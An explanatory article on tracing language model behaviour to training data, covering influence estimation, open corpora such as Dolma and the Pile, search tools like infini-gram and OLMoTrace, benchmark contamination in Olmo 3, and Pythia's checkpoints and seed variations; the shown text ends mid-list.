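# Using training data, checkpoints and gradients to explain language model behaviour

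## Why a finished model does not reveal the influence of its training data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts these step by step until the model predicts a huge collection of text, the training corpus, reasonably well. When a model gives a false date, recites a software licence or relies on a stereotype, one way to explain it is to examine which text the model was trained on, when in training that text appeared and what effect it had.

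Mechanistic interpretability, a better-known line of research, studies a trained network to find the internal mechanisms behind its answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field. Researchers using this approach might locate the components that produce the false date, but they would not identify the documents from which the model learned it.

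To trace a model's behaviour to its training data, researchers need materials from the training run, and most of them never see any. Anyone can download the final parameters of an open-weight model, but often nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) builds fully open models under the name Olmo, and Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that outside researchers cannot properly investigate a model's behaviour from its outputs alone. Ai2 has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and who should get access to training materials is partly a question of policy, but simple arithmetic shows why the core technical claim is correct.

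### How training works

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the penalty for a poor prediction, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

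The gradient is the vector that says how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on an example. It has one entry per parameter, so a model with 32 billion parameters has gradients with 32 billion entries. The training algorithm takes a batch of examples, averages their gradients and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

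The learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers tend to use refinements of this rule, such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each step by them. These averages make up the optimizer state. Developers need them to resume a training run exactly, but the finished model does not use them to answer questions. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training. The data order is the sequence in which the model received the examples, batch by batch.

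Developers repeat these updates in stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token over a broad corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller mix (100 billion tokens for Olmo 3) chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. Olmo 3's developers then trained it further on long documents.

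Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference training, it receives pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the updates make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and the updates make successful attempts more likely. Some developers publish a checkpoint from the end of each stage so that others can see at which stage a behaviour appeared. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 from the base model and each of these three stages.

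Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. For Olmo 2 32B Instruct, *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data. But post-training shapes much of how a model answers, so a text's share of the total is a poor guide to its effect. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns partly from text it generated during the training run, which is not in any corpus unless somebody logged it.

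### Influence as a counterfactual

To say that a training example influenced an output is to make a claim about a second model, the one that the same training procedure would have produced had the example been absent. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, writes the simplest version as a difference between two losses:

influence of example z on a test case = loss on the test case after training without z − loss on the test case after training with z

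A positive value means the example helped the model with that test case, and a negative value means it hurt. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) still starts from the same counterfactual.

The measured effect of removing a dataset depends on how long the model trained without it runs. If a researcher removes a whole dataset and trains on what remains, the run also gets shorter, so a large dataset can look influential simply because the second model had less training. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) compares this with a version in which both models train for the same number of steps, which avoids the exaggeration. Both versions are valid, but the first measures the combined effect of removing the data and shortening training, while the second holds the amount of training fixed.

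Randomness in training also makes influence hard to measure. Training usually starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently on the same test case. Comparing one run that includes an example with one that omits it may therefore mostly measure noise. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the uncertainty in one example's influence takes roughly four times as many runs.

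Measuring the influence of every example directly is also too expensive, because it takes one full training run with all the data and another for each example left out. Olmo 2 32B Instruct was trained on about 3.2 billion documents. Ettinger and colleagues report that a single run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Researchers therefore retrain models on altered data, which is called counterfactual retraining, only for a few chosen changes. For the rest they use training data attribution, which is any method that scores examples by their estimated influence on a chosen output. The classic example is influence functions, which make the estimate from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

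### Presence and resemblance

Showing that a text is in the training corpus, or that it resembles what the model wrote, does not establish that the text influenced the model's output. Both facts are useful, and they are easier to check than influence.

OLMoTrace, built by Liu and colleagues, finds passages in an Olmo model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data, and displays the documents that contain them. When the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool displayed documents containing the same words. Such a match shows that the text was in the training data and that the answer resembles it. But if many documents contain the same fact, deleting any one of them might not change the answer. The developers warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output.

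A model can complete a text word for word without having been trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model reproduced exactly when given the first. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Some sequences had near-duplicates elsewhere in the corpus, some survived as shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen that text. When a stricter filter also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%. Most of these completions therefore depended on related training text rather than on the exact copies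 that a search would have found first.

Someone without access to the training corpus can use a membership inference attack, which tries to infer from the model's behaviour whether a particular text was in the corpus. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) finds that strong attacks can beat chance on pretrained language models, though the best methods often need too much compute to run at that scale. Even a perfect attack would show only that the text was in the corpus, not how it influenced the model.

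### Two datasets, one model

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. Its loss on a data point x is half the squared error, ½(θ − x)², so its total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the data. The model therefore ends at θ = 5 whether it is trained on {2, 4, 9} or {5, 5, 5}. The two finished models are identical, so testing their outputs or inspecting their parameters cannot show which dataset each was trained on.

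If we drop the last point from each dataset and train again, the first model moves to 3, the mean of 2 and 4, while the second stays at 5. The last point made a difference only to the first model, and nothing in the finished models shows this.

The gradients on individual points do reflect the training data. For this loss, the gradient on a point x is θ − x, so at θ = 5 the points 2, 4 and 9 have gradients of 3, 1 and −4. Training stopped there because these gradients sum to zero. In the other dataset, where every point is 5, every gradient is zero. But the formula contains x, so nobody can work out the gradients from θ alone.

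The same three points illustrate several of the earlier distinctions:

- The point most like the output of 5 is 4, and removing it moves the model only to 5.5. The point least like the output is 9, and removing it moves the model furthest.
- Influence depends on the test case. By the formula above, having 9 in the data has an influence of +10 on the prediction of another 9, −4 on the prediction of a 2, and exactly zero on the prediction of a 4.
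- Effects need not add up. Removing 2 shifts the model by 1.5 and removing 4 shifts it by 0.5, but removing both shifts it by 4.

Leaving one example out of the training data generally does little to a model's overall behaviour, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. But related examples can have a combined effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A search for the single document behind a language model's behaviour may therefore find nothing, even when a group of documents clearly caused it.

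Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that two datasets with no example in common can also give a real network practically the same parameters, because each update depends only on an average gradient and different batches can have nearly the same average. This is hard to do deliberately with real data. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that existing methods for building substitute batches leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between repeat runs. Two real corpora are therefore unlikely to produce the same language model by accident. The mean example is an extreme case, but real networks have the same underlying problem, because their parameters are the net result of many updates and contain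 no record of what each example contributed.

Having the training data as well as the final model helps only to a limited extent. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) consider a researcher who has both but has no checkpoints and cannot rerun the training. They argue that this researcher cannot determine what an example contributed to the original training, but can measure how sensitive the final model is to it by continuing training with and without the example and comparing the results. In the mean model, further training on {2, 4} takes θ from 5 to 3, the same value that retraining from scratch on {2, 4} would give. In a large network the two results may differ, because the final parameters depend on the path that training took.

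A small change to the example shows that a point's influence can depend on the order of training. Suppose θ starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each point in turn, once per point. In the order 2, 4, 9 it ends at 5.75, and leaving out the 9 lowers this result by 3.25. In the order 9, 4, 2 it ends at 3.125, and leaving out the 9 lowers this result by 1.125. The data and the update rule are the same in both cases, but the influence of the 9 is almost three times as large when it comes last.

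### The evidence each question needs

| Question | Evidence needed | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Was this text seen? | The training corpus | A model can complete a text that its corpus does not contain word for word |
| When did the model learn this? | Checkpoints from across the run | The final parameters show only where training ended |
| What had the model seen by then? | The data order, together with the corpus | The corpus alone does not show which texts came before a given checkpoint |
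| Which examples pushed the model this way? | Parameters, data and gradients | A text that matches the output may have had little effect on it |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Training code, a checkpoint with its optimizer state, the data, and the computing power to retrain | Scores from gradients are estimates of this answer |

Developers rarely release gradients as files. The materials published with Olmo 3 include data, code, checkpoints and training logs, but no gradients. A gradient is a function of the parameters and an example, so anyone who has a checkpoint, the example and the code for the loss can recompute it, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Storing gradients for a whole training set would be impractical. At two bytes per entry, one gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. Storing one for each of 3.2 billion documents would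 take about 200 exabytes for a single checkpoint, and the gradients change whenever the parameters do.

Optimizer state depends on earlier batches, so a researcher cannot work it out from one checkpoint and must either have a saved copy or rerun the earlier training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, needed both a checkpoint and its optimizer state to replay the last part of several training runs with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They kept the rest of the data and its order the same. If the order had also changed, they could not have told whether a difference in behaviour came from the pronouns or from the new order.

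## Open training corpora and the tools for searching them

Much of the research that traces behaviour to training text relies on a few open corpora and on tools that can search trillions of tokens. The main corpora are Dolma and its successor Dolma 3, both from Ai2, and the older Pile, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

### How Ai2 made Dolma

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) gave two main reasons for publishing a corpus. First, the developers of the strongest models disclosed little about their data, so outsiders could not study how the make-up of a corpus affects a model. Second, people building applications needed to know what a model had learned from, since models tend to do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. The team followed known industry recipes where it could, and kept only English text, so that findings on Dolma would carry over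 to other models.

The version they describe contains about three trillion tokens in more than four billion documents:

| Source | Kind of text | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages | 2,479 |
| GitHub | Code | 411 |
| Reddit | Social media | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | Academic papers | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | Public-domain books | 6 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedic text | 4 |

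The web pages went through the most processing:

1. A classifier scored each page for English, and the team dropped pages that scored below 0.5. This removed 61.7% of the data by size. A first pass over repeated paragraphs then removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly page headers and navigation menus.
2. Deleting repeat crawls of the same web address removed 53.2% of the remaining documents. Deleting identical documents removed 14.9% of what was left.
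3. Simple quality rules removed text that did not look like prose, such as paragraphs that did not end in punctuation.
4. Classifiers removed hateful and sexual sentences, and pattern matching masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.
5. A last pass removed paragraphs that still occurred elsewhere in the collection.

The final operation, mixing, combines files from different sources and sets their proportions. Reading a source's files more than once gives it more weight.

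To choose between filters, the Dolma team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens with and without each filter. A strict threshold for toxic content generally produced better models than a lenient one, but it would have removed about a third of the web text instead of 5.5–7.3%. The team chose the lenient threshold to reach its target corpus size. Dolma therefore contains a good deal of text whose removal generally improved models in the team's experiments, which is relevant when explaining why a model trained on it writes something offensive.

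Because of this processing, searching the live web is a poor substitute for searching the corpus. The corpus may contain only half the paragraphs of a page that is still online, and only a few copies of a notice that appears on a million websites.

### The pool and the mix in Dolma 3

Developers usually collect more text than they train on. The pool is everything they have collected and cleaned, and the mix is the selection that the model actually trains on. Descriptions of Dolma 3 quote both, so its size can appear as more than nine trillion tokens or as less than six. Ai2's documentation for Olmo 3 gives these approximate figures:

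| Training stage | Pool (tokens) | Mix used for training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.3 trillion | 5.9 trillion |
| Mid-training ("Dolmino") | 2.2 trillion | 100 billion |
| Long documents ("Longmino") | 640 billion | 50 billion for the 7-billion-parameter model, 100 billion for the 32-billion one |

The pretraining pool combines web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedic text. Olmo 3's post-training data is a separate collection called Dolci.

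Olmo 2 had the same arrangement on a smaller scale. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 832.6 billion tokens of high-quality text for mid-training, from which the developers drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion. Each model trained on only a minority of that text during mid-training, so a researcher has to search the sampled mix, not just the full pool, to establish that a model trained on a particular document.

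Sometimes no index of a model's exact training mix is available. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which studies where models' statements about themselves come from, counted phrases in Dolma 1.7 as a substitute for Olmo 2's pretraining data and warned that the resulting rates were approximate.

### The Pile and its books

EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020 and later trained the Pythia models on it. Soldaini and colleagues count 387 billion tokens in the Pile, about an eighth as many as in the first version of Dolma. One component, Books3, contained the text of roughly 197,000 books taken from a pirate site. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, had Books3 removed from the site that hosted it, and the Pile's main public download also disappeared. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3 out of Dolma because of the lawsuits involving it.

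In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on cases against Anthropic and Meta, which had both downloaded Books3 among other collections. Each judge found that the training was fair use on the facts of his case, but the judge in the Anthropic case held that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. This complicates repeating a Pythia study, because retraining a Pythia model exactly requires a copy of Books3.

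Studies that don't require retraining a model are easier to repeat. Anyone can still download Pythia's checkpoints and test them, and in 2026 *Who Put the I in AI?* counted phrases through an existing index of the Pile, without a separate copy of the corpus. But if a researcher retrains a model on a version of the Pile without the books, any difference from the original run might come from their absence.

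Nobody can reliably detect copyrighted text in a large web crawl, as Soldaini and colleagues concede, so the Common Pile starts from sources with known terms. EleutherAI and its partners released it in 2025, with eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its makers trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. New studies can use the Common Pile with less legal risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk for older studies of Pythia, which was not trained on it. It also has little recent fiction or journalism, so it is less useful for explaining what commercial models learned from either.

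### How infini-gram finds a string

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that uses an index called a suffix array, because reading the whole corpus for every query would be far too slow. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, so a corpus has one suffix for every token. The index lists the starting position of each suffix, with the suffixes in alphabetical order.

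Take a corpus of six words, "the cat sat on the mat", with positions numbered from 0:

| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starts at position |
|---|---|
| cat sat on the mat | 1 |
| mat | 5 |
| on the mat | 3 |
| sat on the mat | 2 |
| the cat sat on the mat | 0 |
| the mat | 4 |

A search for "the" works as follows:

1. Because the list is alphabetical, all suffixes that begin with "the" sit together in one block.
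2. The software compares "the" with the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the start of the block, and repeats until it finds the first row. It finds the last row the same way.
3. The number of rows in the block is the count, here 2.
4. The positions in those rows, 0 and 4, show where each occurrence begins, so the software can open the surrounding document.

The real index sorts the numerical codes of tokens instead of letters, but the procedure is the same. Doubling the corpus adds only one comparison to each search, so searching a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 41 comparisons.

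The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes, and a single machine with 128 processors built it in around two days. Counting a string takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, with the index files kept on disk. The older method of storing a count for every five-token sequence would take 28 terabytes for a corpus of that size and could not count longer sequences.

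Infini-gram counts only exact matches for what the user types, so a search can easily undercount a phrase. For each phrase, *Who Put the I in AI?* added up the counts from separate searches for capitalised and lower-case forms, and for straight and curly versions of any apostrophe. Comparing counts across corpora also requires dividing each count by the size of its corpus. A count of 1,000 is 2.6 per billion tokens in the indexed Pile but 0.4 per billion in Dolma 1.7.

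### From an answer to training documents

OLMoTrace runs this kind of search on a model's answer. Answers in the developers' tests averaged 458 tokens. An answer of that length contains more than 100,000 possible passages, and checking each one would be slow. Liu and colleagues found that one search per starting position is enough to find the longest match that begins there.

Suppose the answer includes "the cat slept". The toy corpus does not contain this phrase, so the search ends where it would appear in the list, between "the cat sat on the mat" and "the mat". The longest match must be with one of these two neighbours. The first starts with the same two words as the phrase, so the longest match beginning at "the" in the answer is "the cat".

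OLMoTrace then decides what to display:

1. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one, runs across a full stop or line break, or begins or ends in the middle of a word.
2. For each remaining match, it multiplies together the frequencies of the individual tokens in the training data. It keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
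3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score based on the words that a document shares with a query. The query here is the user's prompt together with the model's answer.

Finding the matches and retrieving the documents took about 4.5 seconds per answer. The developers had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked ones averaged 1.82 and the top five 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is on the same topic as the answer, not whether it influenced the model.

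In one of the developers' examples, an Olmo model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. As one step, the model calculated the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, and OLMoTrace found the same calculation word for word in the post-training data. The match shows that the model could have learned the calculation from this data, but not that it needed that document to solve the problem.

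Short matches are weak evidence even of copying, because ordinary prose is full of common phrases. Liu, Min and colleagues tested human-written documents that they had kept out of their index of the Pile, and they removed indexed documents that overlapped heavily with these. At a typical point in the test documents, the preceding six tokens occurred in the same order somewhere in the Pile. People therefore often produce six-token matches with the Pile without copying from it. A long match with unusual wording is much harder to explain by chance.

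### Why paraphrases escape exact search

A model can learn from a text that shares no long phrase with its answer, and an exact search will not find that text. Even a small difference in wording can make an exact search miss most of the relevant text. In FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational web pages, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports these counts and presents a search engine that also accepts similar words and small insertions and deletions. The engine represents each word as a vector, tries replacements with similar vectors, and drops any sequence that the corpus does not contain before moving on to the next word.

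Yoneda and colleagues used it to look for leaked test questions. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and a model trained on those questions may score higher than its ability warrants. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks as present in FineWeb-Edu. The softer search flagged another 36, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand. One question asked for the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus contained the same problem with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by its solution.

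The increase of 29 includes only near-copies, because this method compares texts word by word. It cannot match "U.S." with "United States", let alone match a question with a version rewritten from scratch.

Renaming the variables in code can also make its source harder to trace, even though the program still does the same thing. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. Beyond 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. This happened because the renaming had broken long matches into short ones that many unrelated files shared.

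### Rewritten benchmark questions in Olmo 3's data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for benchmark questions by meaning instead of wording. They called a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question, so a duplicate could be a reworded copy or a more general version of the same problem.

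One study converted a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data, and all of its post-training data, into vectors that represent meaning. For each test question, it took the closest training texts and used a language model to judge which were duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a set of harder competition problems. Olmo 3's procedure for removing test questions would have caught 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

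The MBPP result is less surprising given that one of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which any large collection of code is likely to contain. The CodeForces figure is less certain, because each question had hundreds of candidate texts and a single mistake by the judge could make it count as duplicated. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, so the researchers added a second judge to reduce such errors. But they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and probably missed many real duplicates.

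To measure the effect on scores, they used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. They had found no MuSR duplicates in the data they searched, so they could add their own. They fine-tuned one copy of the Olmo 3 base model on 10,000 ordinary examples, and another on the same set with 500 examples replaced by rewritten versions of half the MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the second model scored 11.4 percentage points higher on the half of MuSR left out of its fine-tuning data. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family gained 9.9 and 11.4 points.

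So rewritten questions can raise a score even on questions that have no duplicate, and a benchmark can show progress that comes partly from practice on its own style of problem. The size of the effect on Olmo 3's published scores is much less certain:

- The researchers set the number of duplicates per question from an estimate for MBPP. But they duplicated 125 questions at once, so 5% of the fine-tuning data imitated one benchmark.
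- For Olmo 3, the gap on questions without duplicates was absent after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model got worse.
- In a separate experiment, duplicates of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different coding benchmark, from 55% to 67%. That looks more like a real improvement in programming than a trick specific to MBPP.

In another experiment from the same paper, fine-tuning on MuSR duplicates raised accuracy from 66% to about 86–88%, while fine-tuning on the most similar non-duplicate texts left it between 65% and 69%. A search by meaning can therefore also return texts that have almost no effect.

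Exact copies also slipped through. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Ai2 has since corrected the error. Outsiders could discover it only because Ai2 had published the data, so the finding is no reason to think that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

### What corpus counts can explain

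Corpus counts can also help explain how a model arrives at an answer. Drug names have standard endings that indicate a drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics, so a model can answer many questions about a drug from the ending alone. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang et al., 2026) tested this with invented drugs such as "dimicillin" and found that models often described them as real medicines of the class the ending suggested.

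They then took 653 real names and replaced the first part, the ending or both with invented syllables. They measured how much probability the model gave to the correct definition each time. The share due to the ending is:

ending's share = (P(real ending only) − P(all invented)) / (P(real name) − P(all invented))

Suppose the model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real and 0.1 when everything is invented. The ending's share of the increase from 0.1 to 0.9 is then 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. The researchers calculated the first part's share in the same way and attributed the remainder to knowledge of the whole name.

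For the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the ending of the drug's name dominated for 120 drugs and the whole name for 115. For 384 others, the model did not reliably distinguish the real name from an invented one. Relying on endings can lead to mistakes. For example, when asked about antazoline, the model described how naphazoline works.

Because Olmo 3's corpus is public, Mo and colleagues could compare these shares with how often each drug name occurs in it. Ai2 reports that Mo and colleagues used infini-gram for the study. Thirty-seven of the drugs did not occur at all, and 28 occurred more than a million times. In the multiple-choice test, the model tended to rely more on the whole name (a rank correlation of 0.17) and less on the ending (−0.21) when the name occurred more often. Both correlations are statistically significant but weak, so frequency leaves most of the variation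 between drugs unexplained. One possible reason is that counting generic names misses pages that use only the brand name.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) relates term counts in pretraining data to a model's internal representations. In some models, a linear formula can turn the internal vector for "France" into the one for "Paris", and the same formula works for other countries and their capitals. The paper finds that such formulas work better for relations whose paired terms occur together more often in the data, and that this holds throughout pretraining. Pythia's developers had earlier found a link between how often terms occur and how accurately a model answers questions about them.

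In both cases the evidence is correlational. Facts that appear often in a corpus may also appear in clearer sentences or more varied contexts, and either could help a model learn them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models on datasets that differ only in how often a fact appears.

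## Model suites that preserve checkpoints and data order

Checkpoints and a record of the data order let researchers narrow a search of the training corpus to a particular point in training. To tell whether a result depends on the model's size, its data or chance, they also need several models that differ in only one respect. A model suite is a family of models that one team trains with a common recipe so that others can make such comparisons. EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023, and later suites have largely followed its design.

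### The design of Pythia

Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, with one model of each size trained on the Pile and one on a deduplicated copy. The sizes are 70, 160 and 410 million parameters and 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI later added models of 14 and 31 million parameters at the request of interpretability researchers.

Within each set of eight, every model received the same batches in the same order. A batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with one batch and one update per step, so each model processed about 300 billion tokens. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model:

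- one at step 0, before any training
- ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, for studying the start of training
- 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps, up to the end of the run.

The 16 models have 2,464 checkpoints in total. Earlier public suites had far fewer. Biderman and colleagues counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each suite, and found two for Meta's OPT models and eight for BLOOM, a multilingual suite.

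The Pile contains 334 billion tokens when counted with Pythia's tokenizer. Soldaini and colleagues' Dolma paper gives a count of 387 billion, using a different tokenizer. The Pythia models trained on the standard Pile processed only about nine tenths of it, so finding a document there does not prove that they trained on it. Removing near-duplicates cut the dataset to 207 billion tokens, and the models trained on this version went through it about one and a half times.

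Comparing the two sets of models can show what repeated text does, but it requires some care because the models trained on deduplicated text began a second pass through it at about step 99,000 and saw only repeated text from then on. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard benchmarks, and no sign that the second pass hurt.

### Finding what a model had processed by step 65,000

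Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a drug's name had appeared in training by step 65,000. Pythia's developers reported that the larger models' accuracy began to track the frequency of terms after roughly this point. The developers' instructions, which Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, has copied, make the count possible:

1. Work out the amount of text. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, 65,000 steps come to 136,314,880,000 tokens, in 66,560,000 sequences. This is about 45% of the run.
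2. Download the pre-shuffled training data for the right set of models, standard or deduplicated, and join the files with the script provided. An unshuffled copy will not work, because it stores documents of uneven length instead of the sequences used in training.
3. Run the tool called the batch viewer. Batches are numbered from 0, so the checkpoint at step 65,000 has processed batches 0 to 64,999. The tool saves them as rows of token numbers. At two bytes per token the full output takes about 273 gigabytes, so it is easier to extract a few thousand batches at a time.
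4. Convert the numbers back to text with Pythia's tokenizer and count the name.

Each row contains 2,049 tokens. According to an older copy of the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the model has to predict the next token at each of 2,048 positions, so the last position needs one more token as its answer. The training software joined documents end to end, with a marker between them, and then cut the result into rows, so a row can begin in the middle of one document and end in the middle of another.

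A count from the raw corpus is the same for every checkpoint, so it can differ from the number of times the model has processed a term. If a name occurs 1,000 times in the deduplicated Pile, spread evenly, a search returns 1,000, but a model trained on that corpus would have processed the name about 660 times by step 65,000 and about 1,450 times by the end of the run.

The same calculation can start from a passage and find the checkpoints on either side of it. If a passage is in sequence 70,000,000 (counting from 0), dividing by 1,024 puts it in batch 68,359. The model had not trained on that sequence at the step 68,000 checkpoint but had by the step 69,000 checkpoint. A researcher can test both checkpoints, but the model also trained on about 2.1 billion tokens of other text between them, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of that passage.

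The pre-shuffled files spare researchers from rebuilding the Pile, but they still include its disputed books.

### Why the order and the recipe stay the same

At any given step, Pythia models of different sizes from the same set have processed the same text. If the 12-billion-parameter model can answer a question at step 65,000 and the 410-million-parameter model cannot, the reason is not that the smaller model hadn't reached the relevant text. The fixed order also lets researchers repeat part of a run with one change, as Pythia's developers did when they changed pronouns in the training data.

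Training every model in a suite with the same settings helps rule out explanations other than size for differences between the models. The Pythia team used one batch size throughout, which was four to eight times the usual size for models below a billion parameters. It also used an arrangement of layers that developers generally avoid below about six billion parameters. The team expected this to hurt the small models, but they matched OPT models of the same size. Some settings still had to vary. The learning rate, for example, starts about eight times higher for the smallest of the original models than for the largest.

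Keeping the training setup consistent across Pythia's models took a lot of compute. In the first version, three model sizes used batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate of the two largest models fell to zero instead of a tenth of its peak. The team retrained the entire suite to remove these differences. It did not expect the findings to change, and they did not. Training one model of each size took 136,070 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the 12-billion-parameter model. Training on two datasets for each of the two versions brought the total to 544,280 GPU-hours.

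A few inconsistencies remain. The one-billion-parameter model uses a different number format from the rest because its loss jumped late in training and did not recover in the original format. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), an unsigned note, also reports that the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models used a different kind of random initialisation. If so, a difference between the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models may not be due to size alone.

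### Repeated runs with different seeds

The original release has only one run for each size and dataset, so researchers cannot use it to measure how much a result depends on chance. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and training again with a new seed gives another possible outcome of the same recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds runs with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size including the originals. It includes about 7,000 checkpoints from the 45 new runs and the shuffled data for each seed.

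Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but individual answers varied much more. Agreement between runs, measured with Cohen's kappa, settled at about 0.5. Kappa is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On questions with four equally likely answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on about five questions in eight. An explanation of why one Pythia model gave a particular answer may therefore not hold for another run of the same recipe, even if both runs have the same overall score.

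Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. If EleutherAI had released only one of these two, researchers might have underestimated how well models of this size usually perform.

The team also sorted checkpoints into five states, using statistics of the parameters such as their average size. The eight stable runs moved through the states in sequence, while the two outliers departed from this sequence well before their scores fell. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which limits its use as an early warning.

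PolyPythias has two limitations that matter for tracing behaviour to data:

- Each new seed changes both the initial parameters and the batches, so the runs cannot separate the two effects. The software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so a new seed produces different sequences and not just a new order. Because a run stops before the end of the standard Pile, different seeds may also leave out different documents.
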